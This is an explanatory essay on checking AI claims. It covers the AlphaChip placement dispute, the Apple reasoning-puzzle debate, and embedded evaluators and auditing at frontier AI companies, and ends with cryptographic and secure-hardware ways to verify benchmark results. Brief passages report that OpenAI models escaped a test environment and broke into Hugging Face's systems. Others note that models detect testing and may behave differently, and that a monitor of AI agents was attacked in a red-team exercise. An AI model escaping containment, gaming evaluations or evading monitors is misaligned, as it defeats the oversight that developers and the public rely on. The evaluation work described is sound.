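In June 2021, Google researchers published a method in Nature for arranging the parts of a computer chip. Google later named it AlphaChip. A chip has large components called macros, such as memory arrays, and far more numerous small "standard cells". Designers position the macros so that the wires stay short and uncrowded. The researchers claimed that in under six hours their method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Their main results covered five blocks of TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

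They also reported beating two older programs, simulated annealing and RePlAce. Simulated annealing makes many small random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. RePlAce treats the parts as electric charges that push each other apart.

AlphaChip learns by trial and error. As *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, it places the macros one by one, another program arranges the standard cells, and AlphaChip then receives a reward based on the result. Wiring up every trial layout in full would take too long, so the reward depends on an estimate called the proxy cost, where lower is better:

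proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

For each connection, the program estimates the wire length as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the points it joins. Density is the average for the most crowded tenth of the grid squares, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are in a similar way. AlphaChip trains on other blocks before it is used on a new one, which is called pre-training. For the main results in Nature, it was pre-trained on 20 blocks for 48 hours.

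### The first replication and Google's reply

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested Google's public code at the University of California, San Diego. Google had released two important parts only as compiled programs, so the team worked out what they did and rewrote them. The team then compared the methods on three public chip designs, each in two manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing got a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in four of the six cases and shorter wires in five, while AlphaChip did better on a measure of timing in four. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the two larger designs.

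Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip paper, and Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not run the method described in Nature. The table shows the main differences and the settings for a second San Diego study that responded to them.

| | Nature, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 blocks | None | Google's model, pre-trained on 20 blocks |
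| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The most serious objection was that the 2023 test left out pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging the Go program AlphaGo without training it on any games. On Ariane, a public processor design, Google had found that AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to come close to the results it got in six hours with pre-training.

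The San Diego team had a reasonable defence for not using the pre-trained model. In 2023 Google wrote in its instructions that the model could not be shared, and that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the paper. Still, the team's results were evidence about AlphaChip without pre-training, and Google was right that the main results in Nature relied on pre-training.

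The two sides also disagree about whether Google approved the replication. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) writes that Google engineers reviewed the work before publication and raised no objections. Goldie and colleagues write that the engineers objected in writing and in meetings to the small computing budget, and that the lead authors heard of the study only after it came out. Outsiders would need the correspondence to tell who is right.

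### The second replication

Google released a pre-trained AlphaChip model in August 2024. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They also trained for twice as long as recommended. To check that they were running AlphaChip properly, they tested it on the only 7 nm design Google had published. They got a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than Google's 0.787.

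They then ran nine cases, three designs in three technologies. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six and shorter wires in seven, and AlphaChip had better timing in six. These are the results for BlackParrot, a processor design with 220 macros, in the 45 nm technology:

| Method | Wire length | Proxy cost | Computing, in CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip from scratch | 47.8 m | 1.057 | 19,068 |
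| AlphaChip pre-trained | 33.2 m | 0.970 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 0.878 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 m | 1.151 | 0.3 |
| Commercial program (Cadence) | 23.1 m | 1.024 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 25.9 m | 1.263 | Not applicable |

Pre-training shortened AlphaChip's wires by 31% here, so Google was right that leaving it out could matter a lot. But the wires were still 15% longer than those produced by annealing and 43% longer than those produced by the commercial program. Pre-training also let AlphaChip handle a version of Ariane four times the usual size, on which training from scratch had failed. On the ordinary Ariane, pre-training saved little time, contrary to Google's experience.

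Goldie and colleagues had objected to the commercial comparison because the software was newer than AlphaChip and might have built on it. The San Diego team therefore tested one design with two older versions, 19.1 and 20.1, which predate the Nature paper, and got similar results.

The human experts' layout had the worst proxy cost in the table but shorter wires than AlphaChip's, which suggests that the proxy is a poor guide. To test this, the team ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts by proxy cost and by their final measurements, and calculated the Kendall correlation τ. If there are no ties, two layouts picked at random come in the same order on both rankings with probability

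(1 + τ) / 2

For wire length τ was 0.40, so the proxy put 70% of pairs of layouts in the right order. For the two timing measures τ was 0.05 and 0.09, or 53% and 55% of pairs, barely better than chance. But the team included only layouts with a low proxy cost, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. Goldie and colleagues had criticised the first study for a similar restriction, and pointed out that successful AI systems often train on a rough proxy.

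The second study also has limits. It still used half as many experience collectors as the Nature paper, although an earlier Google paper suggests that adding more mainly saves time. It also left out a newer program that Google now recommends for arranging the standard cells. Leaving it out is fair for testing the 2021 claim, but makes the study less informative about AlphaChip as Google uses it today.

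### Where the critics went wrong

In 2023 the San Diego team reported that AlphaChip depended on an initial layout from commercial software, a step the Nature paper had not mentioned. AlphaChip's wires were 7 to 10% shorter when it started from that layout than when every part started at the same point. Goldie and colleagues called the test contrived, because putting all the parts at one point had disrupted how the program grouped standard cells. When the San Diego team repeated the experiment with newer code and a 7 nm design, the commercial layout no longer gave a benefit. Google should have described the step in its paper, but the evidence that the paper's results depended on it now looks weak.

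The first study was also hard to reproduce. The program that grouped the standard cells produced different groups on each run, and the team can't recreate the exact inputs it used. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for other circuit files and didn't receive them. The data and scripts for the second study are public, and other researchers have reproduced its annealing results.

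Markov's critique combined the 2023 replication with an unpublished study from inside Google. Some of its points hold up, such as the objection that the six-hour figure left out pre-training time. But Markov also concluded that there was "likely data contamination", on the grounds that Google had not released its training blocks and they might resemble the test blocks. Outsiders can't rule out an overlap without seeing the training blocks, but that doesn't make an overlap likely.

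According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov co-authored the unpublished Google study and worked for Synopsys, which licenses competing software, and the article disclosed neither fact. The publisher, ACM, has since attached an expression of concern about the article's disclosures. Kahng also had a stake, because he co-created RePlAce, which the Nature paper claimed to beat. But he had also written the commentary that introduced the paper in Nature, and he later retracted that commentary.

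Nature added a note to the AlphaChip paper in September 2023, warning that its performance claims were in question, and began a second peer review. Goldie and colleagues quote an April 2024 message in which an editor said there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, Nature removed the note and published the authors' addendum giving more details of the method. This outcome indicates that the paper needed no major correction, but it does not establish that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives. An engineer whom Google had fired alleged fraud in court filings, but Google's investigator stated under oath that the engineer had admitted having no evidence for this suspicion.

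### What would settle the chip dispute

Google's best evidence comes from its own chips. In a blind comparison of 20 TPU blocks in 2020, engineers preferred AlphaChip to one commercial program by 13 to 4, with three ties, and to another by 15 to 1, with four ties. Google says its licences forbid it to publish the details. It has since used AlphaChip layouts in three generations of TPU, including 25 layouts in Trillium. The chipmaker MediaTek praises the method in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, but combined it with other techniques. This use in production is good evidence that AlphaChip works, because a company wouldn't risk an expensive chip on bad layouts, but it is weaker evidence that a commercial program or annealing would have done worse.

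Outsiders could settle the dispute by running every method on the TPU blocks from the Nature paper, but Google has not released them. In November 2025 the San Diego team still described the data and code as incomplete. Google maintains that its code is fully open source and that a second team inside the company reproduced the results. If the blocks are too sensitive to share, Google could publish its own results on public designs, as a researcher named Madden suggested to Communications of the ACM. By 2026 it had published no such comparison with the older methods.

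For now, the evidence on public designs favours the critics, and the claim about TPUs remains unconfirmed. Other researchers have continued to develop the approach. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip with first treating macro placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but criticises it for needing too many attempts to learn.

### Apple's puzzles

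The second dispute began with a claim that AI models had failed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. In the river crossing, pairs of actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

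The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The paper attributes this to "fundamental limitations" that both kinds share.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared the same month. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, thanked Anthropic's Claude Opus for doing most of the writing. The comment's clearest point is that some of the puzzles were impossible. The river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the models still got zero for not solving it.

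The comment also attributed the failures to limits on how much the models could write. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Apple allowed about 64,000 tokens per answer. If each move takes ten tokens, that is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191 moves). The models were already failing at around ten disks, which would need only about 10,000 tokens for the moves themselves, so the limit can't explain the whole collapse. Lawsen later wrote that the comment had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but by then many people had shared it as a serious rebuttal.

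Small slips are another possible cause. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

chance of a perfect solution = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

If a model gets each move right with probability p = 99.9%, it solves the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with 12. Its score falls almost to zero even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. Apple's researchers also found that giving the models the solution method barely helped, which fits errors in carrying out the method better than an inability to find one.

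Later experiments gave each side some support. In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and the models still struggled at around eight disks. When the team used only solvable river crossings, models handled more than 100 pairs. This is easier than it sounds, because a boat for four is always enough. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. In November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They supplied the strategy, gave each move to a fresh copy of a model and used votes to catch mistakes. The result shows that a system built around a model can solve the puzzle at this size, but not that one model could write out the whole solution.

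Models are now far more capable than the ones Apple tested. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which is incompatible with a general collapse on difficult problems. In ARC Prize's maze game, it wrote its own program to find a route. Neither result measures how many moves it can write out without code before making a mistake, but a program can list the moves more reliably anyway.

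### Rules for checkers

A checker should first reproduce a result that the developer has published, as the San Diego team did with Google's 7 nm design. Otherwise a poor score may come from a mistake in the checker's setup. If missing code or data makes this impossible, the conclusion should cover only the version the checker could run.

Every test item also needs a known solution. Apple's team could have checked the river crossing by computer. With six pairs, there are 12 people and a boat, and each can be on either of two banks, so there are at most 2¹³, or 8,192, arrangements. A program can search them all in well under a second. Where no such search is possible, as with the faulty programming tasks in SWE-bench, a person should solve the item under the same conditions as the model.

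Checkers should publish their code and exact inputs, since they ask the same of developers. They should also send their draft to the people who made the original claim, set a deadline for a reply so that a company can't delay bad news indefinitely, and publish any reply next to the results. A written exchange like this would have settled what Google's engineers objected to in 2023.

Checkers should disclose competing products, shared funding and their own part in any study they cite. Experts in a narrow field often have such ties, as Markram did when he criticised IBM, and excluding all of them would leave few people able to do the work. These ties are a reason to repeat the experiment, but we can't tell from them whether its result was wrong.

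## What access outside evaluators get at frontier AI companies

The San Diego team could test AlphaChip because Google had published some of its code, but AI companies now make many claims about systems that outsiders never see. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meeting a deadline that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the previous autumn. The company defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The claim may well be true, but outsiders can't check it with just a ChatGPT subscription, because it concerns research done inside OpenAI.

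### What each kind of access can reveal

| Access | What an outsider can check | Overclaim it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether the model on sale gets the announced score | A score from a version the company never released, as with Llama 4 Maverick |
| Interface before release | The same, before the announcement | A wrong score, while the company can still correct it |
| Reasoning traces and logs | How the model reached its answers | Memorised answers, or human help that the announcement left out |
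| Internal models | Claims about systems that nobody can buy | A result that the model can't repeat, or that took an enormous computing budget |
| Staff and documents | What the company tried and knew but did not publish | The best of many variants, or a few successes picked from many attempts |

Outside testing before release is well established. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of abilities such as planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that these testers have typically sent questions to a model through an interface, without seeing the company's live internal systems. Testers also have to trust the company to tell them which model is answering, as Artificial Analysis did when it tested Reflection 70B through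 a private service.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons testing a model's final version is not enough. Companies use their models internally long before they release them. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which may change how they behave. The last reason applies to capability claims too, since a score doesn't measure performance in ordinary use if the model behaves differently during tests.

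Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could read the models' raw reasoning. The same kind of evidence showed that GPT-5.2 had remembered a Django option that its task never mentioned.

Outside evaluators who read a company's documents can find that a conclusion rests on weak evidence even when no test contradicts it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research, and judged in May 2026 that the company's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one.

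### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for this kind of checking. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Audits must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

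Audits can vary widely in how much they prove, so the paper sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Access and confidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can speak mainly about one system | The best of current practice in January 2026, and the proposed minimum for all frontier AI |
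| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

By this scale, even a good audit in 2026 can't rule out that a company has hidden something important.

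Brundage and colleagues make eight recommendations. Governments should set up a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, and AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers should pay for studies of audit quality. Auditors should need accreditation, and good-faith auditors should get legal protection. National governments should quickly decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and public agencies should require audits when they buy AI. The last two recommendations are to fund research on the two highest levels and then try them out at leading companies. Brundage's co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would gain from a rule requiring more of it, though these employees also know better than most people what companies refuse to show.

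The proposal concerns safety and security, and only part of it applies to announcements of new abilities. Safety rules often take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability, so a safety auditor has to measure ability anyway. But the company usually prefers a high score at a product launch and a low one in a report on dangerous abilities. A safety auditor therefore looks for abilities the company missed, while someone checking a milestone claim looks for help, luck or leaked answers that inflated the score. Both need the logs and the number of attempts.

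Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. This principle would suit milestone claims well. Under it, o3's December 2024 score on FrontierMath would have expired when OpenAI released a different version of o3.

A more basic obstacle is that a claim has to be definite before anyone can audit it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not routinely make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state their claims and that evaluators build the whole assessment around trying to confirm or refute them. For a claim like Markram's "human brain", most of the benefit would come from having to state the claim, because he would have had to define what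 he meant.

### METR at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company, usually working at its offices. The idea comes from industries such as banking and nuclear power, where inspectors work on site. In the first trial at an AI company, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

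That summer, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had six days on site. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

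In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators continuously. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes but can require redactions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

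Removing the company's veto was a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but if a company does block a review, readers may never learn that it existed.

METR's larger study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the closest that embedded evaluators have come to auditing a capability claim. Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though so far by less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible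 that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The public sentence was therefore literally consistent with the central estimate, but it stated a firm limit where the company's own analysts had been unsure. Testing Claude could not have revealed this discrepancy, because it was between two versions of a document. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

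METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on this, interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measure was an index that combines results from many benchmarks:

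acceleration = index points gained per month since October 2025 / index points gained per month before

METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year at the new rate brings almost two years' worth of earlier progress. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR's overall judgement was a factor of about two, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

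METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

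Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report and acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public now has METR's word as well as Anthropic's, a considerable improvement, but a sceptic who doubts METR's analysis cannot redo it, whereas Martínez could redo the analysis of the bar exam percentiles.

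### OpenAI's four agreements

Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their scopes are narrower than Altman's promise suggests:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms that shape what the public learns |
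|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports, with restrictions on what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | No published results on internal-only models |
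| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published unusually detailed terms for its access to OpenAI's models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many records of earlier runs and written arguments that the models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce employees who take part. Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to that of an OpenAI employee.

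The restriction on internal-only models is the most serious one for milestone claims, because OpenAI's unit-distance proof and its First Proof entries came from unreleased models. Under these terms, Transluce could test such a model, find that it performed much worse than OpenAI had suggested, and be unable to publish the result. The full findings would still go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than management would see them.

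Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. That is about 24 person-months if all six work full-time, compared with about six person-months for METR's study at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

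Apollo's team also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This protects readers from unverified gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony, which is sometimes the only evidence of selective reporting. Meta, for example, would be unlikely to have confirmed Yann LeCun's remark that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

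OpenAI can also request a delay before publication. In the principles it set out in September, it had asked for time to fix problems, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but a false benchmark score needs no such protection, and waiting leaves the original announcement uncorrected for longer.

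NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, so the pilot may still lead to the access Altman described. None of the four agreements covers the scores and discoveries that OpenAI announces, though an evaluator might come across a problem with one while checking something else.

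### Payment and independence

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models, mostly for data analysis. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. METR can afford to refuse payment because donors promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Refusing payment removes the most obvious pressure on an evaluator, but few organisations have such donors, and an industry-wide system would need another source of funds.

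Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with auditing, where accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

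The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access if it decided the arrangement was a mistake, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government examiner. But Gyges's conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check goes too far. METR had criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report before Gyges wrote, and two months afterwards it published its disagreement about the early warning threshold. These findings embarrassed the company only mildly, and we don't yet know what would happen to one that threatened a product launch.

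Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Such work can be valuable to OpenAI without being an outside check in the sense used here.

Charnock and colleagues propose stricter terms than either company has adopted. Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and get any information they asked for unless the company had a specific reason to refuse. Serious unresolved problems would go first to the board and eventually to a government body. Independence under this scheme depends on more than money, because an unpaid evaluator who can't choose what to examine may still miss problems.

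### Government testing

Governments can test models without depending on donors or the companies' goodwill, at least when anyone can download the model. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for low prices, finding that one small American model performed similarly at a lower average cost.

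The measurements may be sound, but CAISI had an interest in the outcome. It is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance and a reason not to rely on foreign AI. A government that wants its country's companies to win is in much the same position as a competitor testing a rival's product. In both cases, the remedy is to publish enough of the method for others to repeat the test.

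DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer's newsletter *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, which criticized the state of official testing in April 2026. The size of the lag depends on the benchmarks used. A model may match last winter's leader in mathematics but only last summer's in programming, so a government could publish a different estimate without either it or DeepSeek having made an error.

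### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on outside testing. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the models with the greatest risks. There are exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company can't find a suitable evaluator.

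California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, but it doesn't require an outside audit. Charnock and colleagues describe a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, that goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety framework rules.

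These rules cover safety, so a company could follow all of them and still announce a benchmark score that nobody had checked. General laws against misleading customers or investors still apply, but they are usually enforced after the harm is done, and proving that the announcement was misleading again requires access to the evidence.

### Why companies limit access

Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a stronger reason than commercial secrecy if one believes, as Amodei does, that AI development is already moving too fast. But the redactions also protect the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell from a redacted page which reason mattered more. What companies keep secret can also change. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's decision in November to publish data on how well its models predict text over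 time, which a company might easily have withheld. Cryptographic methods could in principle confirm some facts without revealing the data behind them.

Giving an evaluator deep access also creates a security risk, because thieves gain another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working in the company's offices on its equipment reduces this risk, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues prefer it to remote access. They also suggest checking evaluators' backgrounds and limiting what evaluators can take away.

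Embedded assessments also take up the company's time, because employees have to prepare documents, answer questions and review drafts, and lawyers have to negotiate each agreement. Standard contracts and a single contact person would help. Companies may also worry that evaluators will find something that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on publication rules in advance, but those rules should not let a company remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

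The hardest part of checking an announcement is doing it fast enough. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at one company. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and by December its successor was near the top of ARC Prize's leaderboard. An audit of every launch would have to be much narrower than METR's study, perhaps covering only the version tested, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the complete results. The company has those records by the time it makes its claim, so an evaluator already inside the company could start reviewing them before the announcement.

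## Technical ways to prove a test result without handing over the model

Readers of METR's Anthropic study have to trust METR because they can't see the evidence that Anthropic removed. Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of this trust. The company wants to keep its model secret, the owner of the test wants to keep the questions secret, and the public wants to know that a named model earned the announced score. At present the test's owner usually gives up some secrecy. ARC Prize and Epoch AI send hidden questions to the companies' servers and rely on promises about how the questions will be handled.

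### Fixing the model and the questions in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets the owner of a file reveal it later and prove that it hasn't changed in the meantime. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A tester can publish the hash of the questions before a test and the questions themselves afterwards, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they match. First Proof's organisers got much the same effect by posting encrypted answers.

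A plain hash gives away a short secret. If the answer to a problem is a number below a million, anyone can hash all the candidates and see which one matches. The tester therefore puts a long random string r in front of the text x and publishes

c = H(r ‖ x)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two strings. Revealing r and x later opens the commitment.

Committing to a model's weights by publishing a hash of them takes almost no effort. If Meta had published a hash of the Llama 4 Maverick weights it tested on Chatbot Arena, anyone who downloaded the public version could have seen that it was a different file. A commitment can also rule out some contamination, because a model can't have trained on questions that people wrote after the company committed to its weights. But a hash doesn't show that the committed model produced the score. A company could also commit to 27 variants and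 reveal only the best one, unless it had to enter every commitment in a public log.

### How many hidden questions are enough

A small set of hidden questions exposes only large exaggerations. If a model really solves a share p of such questions, and the test has n of them, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

FrontierMath's held-out set had 50 problems. For a model that solves 10% of such problems, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or about 4.2 points. A claimed score of 25% is 15 points higher, or about 3.5 standard errors, and a 10% model would do that well by luck only about once in 1,000 tests. Fifty problems are therefore enough to detect a gap as large as the one between o3's two scores, but too few to distinguish 10% from 14%, or five correct answers from seven.

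| Hidden questions | Standard error at 10% | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 8.5 points |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |

A tester would need about 480 questions to have an 80% chance of telling a 14% score from a 10% score, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If each question takes a specialist days, a test that size would require a lot of work.

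A check for contamination is even less precise because it compares two scores. With 50 hidden problems and 250 that the company has seen, the standard error of the difference is √(4.2² + 1.9²), or about 4.6 points. A leak would have to add roughly nine points to be distinguishable from chance.

### Running the test on secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how to run a benchmark in one:

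1. The enclave starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a hash of the software together with this key, using a secret key that cannot leave the chip.
2. The company and the tester check the signature. The company then encrypts its model, and the tester encrypts the questions and scoring code, so that only this enclave can open them.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result.
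4. It publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to that result.

Customers can later use the model in an enclave too. The enclave stops if the model's hash doesn't match the published record, and it signs each reply as coming from the tested model. This would have shown which model was answering on Reflection 70B's private service.

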